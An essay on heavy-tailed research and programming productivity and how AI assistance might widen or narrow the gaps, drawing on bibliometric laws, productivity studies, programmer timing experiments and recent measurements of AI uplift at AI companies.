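# Unequal researcher productivity and whether AI assistance helps the best or the median

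## What heavy-tailed productivity means, and what it would be for AI to help the best or the median

Research productivity is the amount of useful work a scientist, engineer or programmer does in a given time. By many measures it is very unequal, with most people near the low end of the range and a few far above it. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme cases are common enough to account for a large share of the total. Scientists' publication and citation records look heavy-tailed, although how much so depends on the measure.

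Many of these people now work with AI systems, and it matters a lot which of them the systems help. In a laboratory where two out of twenty people produce most of the progress, doubling the output of those two adds more than doubling the output of the other eighteen. AI that mainly helps the weaker staff would make the laboratory more equal and somewhat faster, while AI that mainly helps the top researchers would make it much faster and also more dependent on them.

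AI companies have a particular stake in the answer, because their staff use AI to build the next AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed internal data that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied over about 11 weeks in 2026. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI's own help explained much of the change. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

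### Averages and tails

In a group of researchers ranked from least to most productive, the median is the output of the person in the middle, so P(X ≤ median) = 1/2, where X is the output of someone picked at random. More generally, the pth percentile is the value x for which P(X ≤ x) = p/100, so someone at the 90th percentile produces at least as much as 90% of the group. The mean is total output divided by the number of researchers, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n. For adult height, the mean and the median are nearly equal. In a heavy-tailed group, a few people pull the mean well above the median, so "the average researcher" can refer to two quite different people, one with the median output and one with the mean.

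One common heavy-tailed distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the bell curve. In symbols, ln X = μ + σZ, where X is a researcher's output, Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, μ is the logarithm of the median, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, sets how much researchers differ. A lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply. Suppose a researcher is 30% better than a colleague at each of five things, say picking problems, designing experiments, coding, reading results and writing up. If the five multiply, the researcher produces 3.7 times as much.

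With σ = 1, someone at the 90th percentile produces 3.6 times the median and someone at the 99th about 10 times. The top 10% produce about 39% of the total and the top 1% about 9%. These shares are very sensitive to σ. The top 1% produce about 3% at σ = 0.5 and 37% at σ = 2, so we learn little about how concentrated output is from the term "heavy-tailed" alone.

A power law is a distribution whose upper tail falls as a fixed power of the value: P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for any x above a minimum m. If α = 2, doubling the threshold x always leaves a quarter as many people above it. In a lognormal, each doubling leaves a smaller fraction than the one before, so the most extreme values are rarer. The two are hard to tell apart over much of the range. The top 1% produce 10% of the total in a power law with α = 2 and 9% in a lognormal with σ = 1. The gap is wider for the top 0.1%, who produce 3.2% in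 the power law and 1.8% in the lognormal.

Some tails are very extreme. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, give the example of start-ups funded by Y Combinator, where the top 0.5% account for more than two thirds of total market value. A lognormal would need a σ of about 3 to match that. But companies aren't researchers, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its summary of the same review, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), that people often oversell such differences and also often fail to appreciate them.

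A skewed record of success also doesn't necessarily mean an equally skewed spread of ability. Luck compounds too, since winning one grant can make the next easier to win. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compares fighter pilots, American faculty competing for federal research awards, and Olympic athletes. It starts from the observation that a heavy tail could reflect either runaway dominance or a fair chance for skill to accumulate. AI might amplify skill or substitute for it, but it can do much less about the advantage a researcher still has from a lucky grant ten years ago.

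### Five researchers, four kinds of help

Suppose five researchers produce 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 units of output a year. The total is 20, the mean is 4 and the median is 2, and the top researcher produces 60% of the total. Now suppose they could receive any of four kinds of AI assistance.

| Kind of help | Output afterwards | Total | Top researcher's share | Average of the five percentage gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
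| None | 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 | 20 | 60% | – |
| Everyone doubles | 2, 2, 4, 8, 24 | 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone rises to at least 3 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 12 | 25 | 48% | 90% |
| Everyone gains 2 | 3, 3, 4, 6, 14 | 30 | 47% | 113% |
| Multipliers of 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 3, 8, 36 | 49 | 73% | 70% |

AI assistance narrows a gap when weaker performers gain proportionally more, and widens it when stronger performers do. Doubling everyone's output is neutral by that standard, and is probably what people mean by a tool that helps everybody equally. But the top researcher produces 12 of the 20 new units, and their lead over the weakest grows from 11 units to 22.

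Everyone would rise to at least 3 if AI could produce work of a fixed standard by itself, because researchers below that standard would use its work in place of their own and those above it would have no use for it. The flat gain of 2 resembles an assistant that does the same amount of work for every user. Both narrow the gap but add little to the total. The rising multipliers fit a tool whose benefit depends on how well its user directs it, and they widen the gap and more than double the total.

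The last column can be misleading. The rising multipliers add by far the most output of the four kinds of help, but they rank last if we average the five percentage gains, which is a natural way to summarise an experiment. The median researcher's gain can also mislead. That researcher goes from 2 to 3, a gain of 50%, both when everyone rises to at least 3 and under the rising multipliers, but the laboratory's total grows by 25% in the first case and by 145% in the second.

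A gap can even narrow in percentage terms while widening in units. If the weakest researcher's output rises from 1 unit to 3, a gain of 200%, and the top researcher's rises from 12 to 18, a gain of 50%, the proportional gap narrows but the absolute gap grows from 11 units to 15. Who gains most therefore depends on the scale. Percentages are the natural scale for asking whether the weak are catching up, but anyone who wants to know how fast a field will move has to add up units.

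If everyone's output is multiplied by the same number, a lognormal distribution keeps its σ, so with σ = 1 the top 10% still produce 39% of the total. Their share would fall to about 32% if AI assistance reduced σ from 1 to 0.8, and rise to about 47% if it increased σ to 1.2.

All of this assumes that output can be added up, which is a simplification, because five minor results may not amount to one major one. Where only the best result counts, helping the median researcher matters only if it gives that researcher a real chance of producing it.

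### Speed, quantity and value

Uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI assistance raises a person's output, speed or quality, and people often quote uplift figures without saying which they mean. Speed is how quickly a person completes a given task, and quantity is how much they produce, measured in papers or lines of code. Value is what the output is worth to the employer or the field.

The three differ because people change what they do once some tasks become faster. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) considers an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review), at an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each activity, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of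 eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the engineer divides the day to get the most value from it, the uplift in value lies between those two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the uplift in value is 41%, while the number of pull requests rises by 100%.

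The more time AI saves on a task, the more these measures of uplift differ. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks, and the engineer completes five times as many pull requests. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for work that adds little value and that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

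Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research employees, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output as without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for the value of a researcher's work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, since AI probably helps less with the code that matters most, and notes that the figure could drop to around 2 if AI simply writes wordier code. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even so, all three figures are defensible for much the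 same people in the same half-year, and they measure different things: code merged, self-reported output and the value of a researcher's work.

Surveys with separate questions about speed and value show a similar gap. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported saving nearly seven hours a week and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Producing hypotheses faster adds little value if a laboratory is already short of time to test them.

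Who gains more from AI can depend on whether we measure speed or value. If two programmers both write code five times faster with AI, but one spends the saved time on a better experiment and the other on a dashboard nobody uses, their speed gains are equal while the gap in the value of their work widens.

### Experiments, observation and surveys

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks they may use it on. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce is due to the tool. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers took about 20% longer with AI tools. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

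That result is old by the standards of the field, and the trial was hard to repeat. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The developers and tasks studied were therefore not a fair sample, and this selection effect probably made AI look less useful than it was.

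A newer design avoids the problem by giving everybody AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't measure how working with AI compares with working without it.

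In an observational study, researchers look at what people do anyway. This is relatively cheap and can cover enormous numbers of real tasks, but the people who use AI may not be comparable to those who don't. The most productive programmers may adopt a tool first, in which case its users would look exceptional even if the tool did nothing. People also tend to give AI the tasks it does well. METR (2026) used work logs to estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have needed, without AI, for tasks they did with a coding agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision). The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the tasks took with the agent, and METR considered these a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long the code of 41 contributors to an OpenAI project would have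 taken without AI. It also calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved.

Surveys are the easiest way to reach staff inside AI companies, and the only practical way to learn some things, such as which parts of a job feel faster. But respondents have to imagine a month without AI and estimate the difference, and the developers' estimates in the early-2025 trial were off by about 40 percentage points. If strong and weak performers misjudge themselves by different amounts, survey results could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

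Whatever its design, a study of who gains from AI must also measure each person's ability before they get the tool. An average effect doesn't show who gained, as the example of the five researchers illustrates. But people who score badly on a first test have often had a bad day, and they tend to do better on the next one with or without AI. If a study compares only scores before and after, the weakest people will therefore seem to benefit most from almost any tool, even one that has no effect. A control group corrects for this because its low scorers improve too.

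## How unequal scientists are: the evidence of publications, citations and patents

People have been counting scientists' papers for a century, and these counts cover more people than any other kind of evidence on unequal research output. The counts are very skewed, but it is harder to say how much of the skew comes from the scientists themselves.

### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each author had in an index of chemistry papers. Nearly 58% of the chemists had only one. Under the resulting rule, the number of authors with n papers is about 1/nᵃ of the number with one paper, where a is often nearly 2 (Black 2004, *Lotka's law*). If a = 2, a quarter as many people write two papers as write one, and a hundredth as many write ten. The fractions 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to π²/6, so one-paper authors make up 6/π², or 61%, of all authors.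 For the chemists, Lotka estimated a = 1.888, which implies 57%.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, claimed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that half of all papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. That group would be 10 people in a field of 100 authors (10%) and 100 people in a field of 10,000 (1%), so output would become more concentrated as a field grew.

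Price's claim that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors follows from Lotka's law only if the most prolific author has an implausible number of papers. Among 10,000 authors who obey the inverse-square rule, about 6,080 have one paper, 1,520 have two, and 6,080/n² have n. Those with n papers therefore write 6,080/n papers between them. That number falls slowly as n rises, so the total depends heavily on the most papers any one author has. If that maximum is 6,000, about 105 people write half of everything, which is close to Price's 100. But 6,000 papers is one every three days for fifty years. If nobody has more than 100 papers, about 750 people, or 7.5% of the field, write half. Paul Nicholls, an information scientist, tested the square-root claim on published data in 1988 and found that it fitted poorly.

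Lotka's law has held up better, at least as a rough description, but it is weakest for the most prolific authors. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that Lotka had severely truncated his data on the right, where those authors are. The original evidence for the inverse-square rule therefore comes mostly from people with few papers.

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) counted about 15 million scientists who published something between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but their names were on about 42% of the papers. Nielsen and Andersen (2021) found that the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. In a lognormal distribution, that would correspond to σ rising from about 1.25 to about 1.5.

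### Shockley's eight abilities

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, asked in 1957 why people in the same laboratory differ so much in productivity. He collected counts of papers and patents from research laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, and the logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve.

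Shockley's explanation was that a scientist's output of papers is the product of about eight abilities: to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist through the journal's demands for changes. Someone only 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

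How many people reach 26 times the median output depends on whether the eight abilities are correlated. Suppose that they are independent and lognormal, and that being 50% better than the median at any one of them puts a person ahead of 84% of colleagues (one standard deviation above the middle). Only about one person in 2.5 million would be that good at all eight. But someone can also reach 26 times the median by being superb at three and ordinary at the rest. The logarithms of the abilities add, so the standard deviation of log output is √8 × ln 1.5, or 1.15, and about one person in 430 reaches 26 times the median. If people who are good at one of the eight tend to be good at the others, the proportion is higher.

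The model also implies that equalizing one ability would reduce inequality only slightly. If a tool made everybody equally good at writing, σ would fall only from 1.15 to 1.07, because the other seven factors would still vary.

Shockley offered a second mechanism. An invention may require someone to hold several ideas in mind at once, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. Both mechanisms are plausible, but we can't determine from a lognormal curve which is right, or whether either is. Shockley also compared output with salaries and found that a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn a 10% raise, so pay would greatly understate differences in output.

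A lognormal distribution can't account for the staff in the laboratory data who published nothing, because it includes only positive values. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) shows a typical distribution from Shockley's line of work, with papers counted over four years. More than a third of the staff had published nothing, while a very small fraction had written most of the papers. Some of those without papers were presumably doing work that didn't lead to any, and others may have been between papers when the four years ended.

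### Is performance heavy-tailed in general?

Personnel psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a normal curve, and some firms made supervisors grade their staff as if it did. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged this assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 people, mostly researchers but also entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they identified all 490,185 people who had published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors in each of 54 academic fields. They counted each person's articles in those journals, then checked whether a normal curve or a power law fitted the counts better.

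The power law fitted better than a normal curve in all 54 fields. In agriculture, a normal curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among entertainers, it predicts that 5 people would have more than ten Grammy nominations, but 64 did. The result was less clear-cut for politicians, where the power law fitted better in 31 of 42 samples.

A normal curve was easy to beat, though, because almost any skewed distribution would have fit better. The agriculture sample included only authors with at least one article, and they had a mean of 1.91 articles and a standard deviation of 2.54. A normal curve with those values gives 23% of them a negative number of articles.

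James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme skew may come from how performance is measured. They proposed seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the distribution of performance. It has to reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, cover the full range of performers and the full range of performance, apply to a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. In their data, a highly skewed curve fitted better when measures broke one or more of these conditions, and a normal curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting them.

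A count of rare successes can make equally good researchers look unequal. Suppose they each have a 5% chance every year of publishing in a top journal. After ten years, 60% have no such article, 32% have one, 7% have two and 1% have more. A search of journal authors leaves out everyone with none. Of those it finds, 79% have one article and 21% have two or more, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference in talent.

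This kind of chance can't produce the whole tail. If everybody had the same 5% chance, practically nobody would reach ten articles, but 460 agricultural researchers did. So Beck and colleagues have a good case against the exact shapes that O'Boyle and Aguinis reported, but a weaker one against large differences in output.

The best example offered of normally distributed output in research also has a selection problem. Publication counts are close to normally distributed among untenured industrial and organisational psychologists in research-oriented departments. But these departments hire people who already publish and dismiss those who publish too little, which narrows the range of output. Any organisation that selects strongly for past output could look more equal than the field it hires from.

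The dispute is partly about what "performance" means. Beck and colleagues wanted to measure what workers do, while O'Boyle and Aguinis measured the results. A personnel manager might reasonably prefer to measure what workers do, since results depend partly on things outside a worker's control. But results matter more for how fast a research field advances, even if luck distributes them unfairly.

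In 2017 Aguinis returned to the data with Joo and Bradley, using a better method. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* compared the fit of seven distributions, in pairs, on 229 samples. A pure power law, which had fit best in 2012, did so in 5 samples (2%), and a lognormal did in 13 (6%). In 171 samples (75%), the best fit was either an exponential distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff. The latter behaves like a power law up to a point and then falls much faster.

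Output is still unequal when its distribution has an exponential tail. In a plain exponential distribution, the top 10% produce 33% of the total and the top 1% produce 5.6%, compared with 39% and 9% in a lognormal with σ = 1. Someone at the 99th percentile of the exponential distribution produces 6.6 times the median, but almost no one produces hundreds of times as much as a typical colleague.

Joo and colleagues attribute a lognormal distribution to feedback, in which past output makes future output grow faster, and an exponential tail to steady differences in pace, with some people adding more each year than others. If they are right, feedback matters less than many people have thought.

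For researchers, however, the result depends heavily on tie-breaking rules. In 41 of the 54 academic fields, Joo and colleagues couldn't identify a single best distribution from fit alone, so they chose the less flexible candidate, which counted against the lognormal. In agriculture, for example, the remaining candidates were the lognormal and the power law with a cutoff, and they chose the latter because it can take fewer shapes. In the 13 fields where fit alone was enough, the lognormal was the best match in nine, including mathematics, statistics and genetics. Joo and colleagues defend the rules with a simulation in which the full procedure picked the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last rule. But publication counts in five journals are small numbers and may not contain enough information to determine the distribution's shape.

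In the same results, a normal curve fit best in 11 samples, all of people in jobs such as bank teller, card punch operator and paper sorter, and in none of the research fields. This is consistent with Shockley's idea that differences multiply in work that requires many abilities at once, but also with the simpler explanation that there is a limit to how fast anyone can sort paper.

### Ability, luck and head starts

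Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, used the careers of 2,887 physicists to try to separate personal differences from luck. They first looked at when each physicist's most-cited paper appeared. After adjusting for physicists publishing more papers early in their careers, they found that the most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of a physicist's papers, from first to last.

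They then tried a model in which every paper's impact is a random draw from one common pool. It failed, because some scientists produced high-impact papers much more consistently than random draws would allow. Their own model adds a personal factor:

S = Q × p

Here S is a paper's impact, measured by citations in its first ten years, p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same lognormal distribution for everybody, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which extends the model to other creative fields, gives the formula for estimating it:

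Q = exp(average of log S − μ)

where μ is the average of log p. Say one scientist's three papers receive 5, 20 and 80 citations, and another's receive 2, 5 and 12.5. The averages of the logarithms correspond to 20 and 5 citations, so the first scientist's Q is four times the second's. Taking logarithms keeps a single lucky hit from dominating the estimate.

According to *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, the model accurately predicts how a scientist's citations will develop, as well as recognition such as prizes. The physicists' values of Q varied less than the fame of the best ones might suggest. In the fitted model, the variance was about 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, so luck accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation between individual papers. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q wrote papers with 2.9 times the impact of the median scientist's,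 while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck had 9.4 times the impact of one with median luck.

Luck partly averages out over a long career, and the gap between scientists grows because those with a high Q also tend to publish more. The sample includes only physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years, so the spread among everyone who starts a physics career is probably wider.

Good papers also come in runs. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which a person's best works arrive close together, and reports that a model with such streaks matches the Q model's results in comparisons between scientists. Ranking researchers on their last five years may therefore partly reflect who happened to be in a streak.

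The model doesn't justify reading Q as talent, because the mathematics would be the same if Q stood for a famous supervisor, a rich department or good professional contacts. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a study of the same question among programmers, notes that Sinatra and colleagues said they didn't know how far Q depends on education and institution.

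The main alternative explanation to ability is cumulative advantage, the tendency of early success to bring more success. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968 as the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Price modelled it mathematically in 1976. In a simple version, each new paper goes either to a newcomer or to an existing author, whose chance of getting it is proportional to the number of papers they already have. Although all the authors are equally able, the number of papers per author comes to follow a power law, whose exponent approaches 2, the value in Lotka's law, as newcomers become rare.

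Citations can snowball in a similar way. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies that used misprints repeated across reference lists to estimate that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers' lists. This copying brings more citations to papers that already have them, whatever their merits. In the original copying model, success was completely random, which the physicists' careers contradict, but the 2021 paper argues that a modified version could also produce consistently successful scientists.

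We can test cumulative advantage directly by comparing people who were nearly equal before one of them got lucky. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this with a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. Applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as applicants with nearly identical scores just below it. But more funding doesn't necessarily mean more output. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared applicants who narrowly won a major American health-research grant with those who narrowly missed it. More of those who missed it left the field, but the ones who stayed later wrote papers with more impact than the winners did.

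The random timing of the best paper also counts against the simplest kind of cumulative advantage. If every success made the next paper more visible, the biggest hits would tend to come late in a career, and they don't. An advantage that someone acquires before the first paper and never loses would be harder to detect, because it would look exactly like a constant Q. People differ persistently, and part of the difference may come from their circumstances, but I don't think the evidence is strong enough to say what percentage.

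### When a star dies or leaves

If top scientists owe their records mainly to position, others should be able to take their place. Economists have tested this by studying events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The loss was larger for collaborators who worked on similar ideas than for those who had only been nearby, which suggests that the eminent scientists had been supplying ideas as well as access and connections.

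Oettl (2012) studied how the deaths of 149 immunologists affected their co-authors, using acknowledgements in other people's papers to measure how helpful each immunologist had been. After a helpful scientist died, the quality of co-authors' work fell, but the quantity didn't. The deaths of highly productive scientists who hadn't been helpful had no such effect. Publication counts don't distinguish productive scientists who help others from those who don't.

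Losing a star can lead outsiders to contribute more to a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed the subfields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely. The stars' collaborators published less in those subfields afterward, but people who had never worked with the star published roughly 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's approach. In that sense, a star's output overstates what the field would lose, because some of it displaces work that others would have done.

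Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger shock, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities after 1933. In a 2012 study of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments, he found no sign that losing good colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive. In 2016, he compared how the dismissals and Allied bombing affected whole departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades, while departments that lost 10% of their buildings saw a drop of 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging because they had attracted other good scientists.

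The two results are compatible. A department that loses its best people may not find equally good replacements, even if everyone who stays works as well as before. Whether a star is replaceable therefore depends on whether the question is about colleagues, the employer or the field.

### Credit, resources and value

Publication, citation and patent records all credit individuals for work that teams do. *Productivity of a Scientist* analysed more than 53 million authors and close to 90 million papers, and found that the number of papers per author had fallen over the past century, while the number each scientist put their name to stayed fairly stable. This happened because papers have more authors than they used to. If five people each write one paper but put all five names on every paper, each is credited with five papers, though the group has produced only five in total. A laboratory head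 who is named on everything the laboratory produces will look many times as productive as the people who run its experiments. Because of shared authorship, the 1% of scientists whose names were on 42% of papers wrote a smaller share than that.

The counts also partly reflect resources, since the same distribution includes senior biologists with thirty staff and junior ones with two. Dividing output by staff or funding would help, but more able scientists also attract more of both, so the correction could remove some of the difference in ability we are trying to measure.

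Quantity and value can diverge even more with patents. Narin and Breitzman (1995) found that a few inventors at four semiconductor companies held a large share of the patents, much as in Lotka's law. But in eight data sets on inventions and innovations, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the total financial return. An inventor with one highly valuable patent can matter more than a colleague with fifty ordinary ones, so patent counts may misidentify the top inventors as well as misjudge how far ahead they are.

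For staff at AI companies, publication records are a poorer guide still, since much of their work never appears in a paper.

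## How unequal programmers and AI researchers are: timed tests, pay and expert estimates

Timing people on the same task avoids two problems with comparing publication records, which are that researchers share credit and some have bigger staffs. Researchers have timed programmers this way since the 1960s, and the popular idea of the "10x programmer", who gets as much done as ten ordinary ones, comes from one of the first such tests. Few comparable tests of AI researchers exist, so estimates of how much they differ rest mostly on their pay and on expert opinion.

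### The 28-to-1 programmer

In the mid-1960s a programmer could work at a terminal connected to a shared computer (online) or hand in a program and wait for the results (offline). The System Development Corporation, a Californian defence contractor, ran two experiments to find out which was faster. Sackman, Erikson and Grant published the results in 1968 in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*.

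In the main experiment, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One, called Algebra, evaluated equations that a user typed in. The other, called Maze, found the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline, where the results of each run took two hours to come back. Debugging began once the program compiled without serious errors and ended when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

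Programmers debugged faster online than offline, but the differences between individuals were much larger than the difference between the two ways of working. On the Algebra problem, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the Maze problem, the ratio was 26 to 1. Differences between individuals were also large in a second experiment, which used nine trainees and easier problems.

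Sackman and colleagues wrote that one poor programmer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and that employers could save a lot by detecting such people. The data don't support the "10x programmer" claim that the best programmers are many times more productive than ordinary ones. If eleven people take about 10 hours each and one takes 170, the ratio of slowest to fastest is 17 to 1, but nobody is much faster than most of the group.

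In a critique published alongside Grant and Sackman's original article, the computer scientist Butler Lampson objected that they hadn't considered what their figures meant, though his main concern was the comparison of online and offline work (Lampson, 1967). Dickey went back to the raw data in *Programmer Variability* (1981) and found that the slowest and fastest programmers on the Algebra problem had worked under very different conditions. The slowest took 170 hours, including waits for results, working offline in machine language, while the fastest took 6 hours working online in a higher-level language.

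Three of the twelve had used machine language, and a fourth had learned the higher-level language just for the experiment. Dickey excluded these four, allowed for differences in working conditions, and could attribute only a 5-to-1 range to the remaining eight programmers themselves. By then the larger figure was famous. A panellist had mentioned it at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, the trade press had repeated it, and other writers had copied it from there.

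In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) corrected the same data less drastically. Separating the online and offline groups reduced the 28-to-1 ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the machine-language programmers reduced it to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt also objected to comparing the best with the worst at all, because the ratio grows with the number of people tested.

The ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers' times is much larger in bigger groups, even when the times come from the same distribution. Suppose times are lognormal and a typical member of the slower half takes twice as long as a typical member of the faster half. The slowest person will then usually take about 5 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, about 13 times as long in a group of 100, and about 23 times as long in a group of 500.

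Prechelt's preferred measure, which was held fixed in that example, is the median time of the slower half divided by the median time of the faster half. One very slow person barely affects it. The table shows this ratio for the 1960s data. The last two columns use whichever group, online or offline, varied more.

| Stage and program | Slowest to fastest, all twelve | Slowest to fastest, one condition | Slower half to faster half |
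|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Algebra | 16 | 12.6 | 3.7 |
| Coding, Maze | 25 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Debugging, Algebra | 28 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Debugging, Maze | 26 | 12.5 | 2.4 |

### Larger samples

Prechelt was the first to combine data from many such experiments, collecting 1,491 work times from 614 people doing 61 tasks. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The gaps were wider when people had to write a program than when they had to maintain or review one. Longer tasks didn't produce wider gaps, though most took hours rather than weeks.

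Most participants were computer science students, whose training was probably more uniform than that of programmers in the 1960s. But Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had found nearly the same ratio, 1.9, when they gave one task to 166 professionals from 35 organisations in 1984. Both results are weakened by the fact that some people finish early by doing worse work, which makes them look more productive when only time is measured.

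If programmers' speeds follow a lognormal distribution, a ratio of 2 between the faster and slower halves corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. The fastest 10% would then produce 22% of the total output, and the fastest 1% between 3% and 4%. Programmers are therefore much less unequal on small, fixed tasks than scientists appear to be when measured by their publications.

McConnell still defends the tenfold figure. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, he calls a tenfold difference between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. Laurent Bossavit examined the studies behind the claim and found them poorly done, with no real replication. According to Communications of the ACM, he would rather drop the question of how much productivity varies, because nobody agrees on what to measure. McConnell may well be right that many studies contain a tenfold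 range, but the range tends to widen as a group grows, so almost any large enough study will contain one.

Ratios that describe slow programmers can also be mistaken for ratios that describe fast ones. In a later study of Prechelt's, Java programmers' times ran from 3.8 to 63 hours, and the 90th percentile was 3.7 times the median, meaning that a slow programmer took 3.7 times as long as the median one. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) concludes from this ratio that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. The same figures imply that even the fastest programmer was at most about 4.5 times as fast as the median.

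### Good programmers and good days

A single timed task can't distinguish a fast programmer from an ordinary one having a good day, but William Nichols, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had data from repeated tasks that could. For many years the institute had taught a course on planning and quality in which everyone wrote the same ten programs, each taking about an afternoon, and timed their work with a stopwatch, pausing it for breaks. Nichols took the 494 people who had used the language C and ranked them on each program.

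In Changelog Interviews' *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols explains that the spread on any one program looked much like that in the older experiments. The spread on the next program was similar, but many programmers' ranks had changed. Someone who typically ranked about 250th might easily come 125th or 375th, and even the fastest few sometimes fell to around 100th. Nichols found that about half of the total variation was between programmers and half was within each programmer's own results.

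In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed the same 494 people with a different method, using the logarithm of productivity (one divided by the time taken) and allowing for some programs being harder than others. By this method, 37% of the variation in productivity was within programmers. The share was 36% among 20 experienced Norwegian developers who did five longer tasks.

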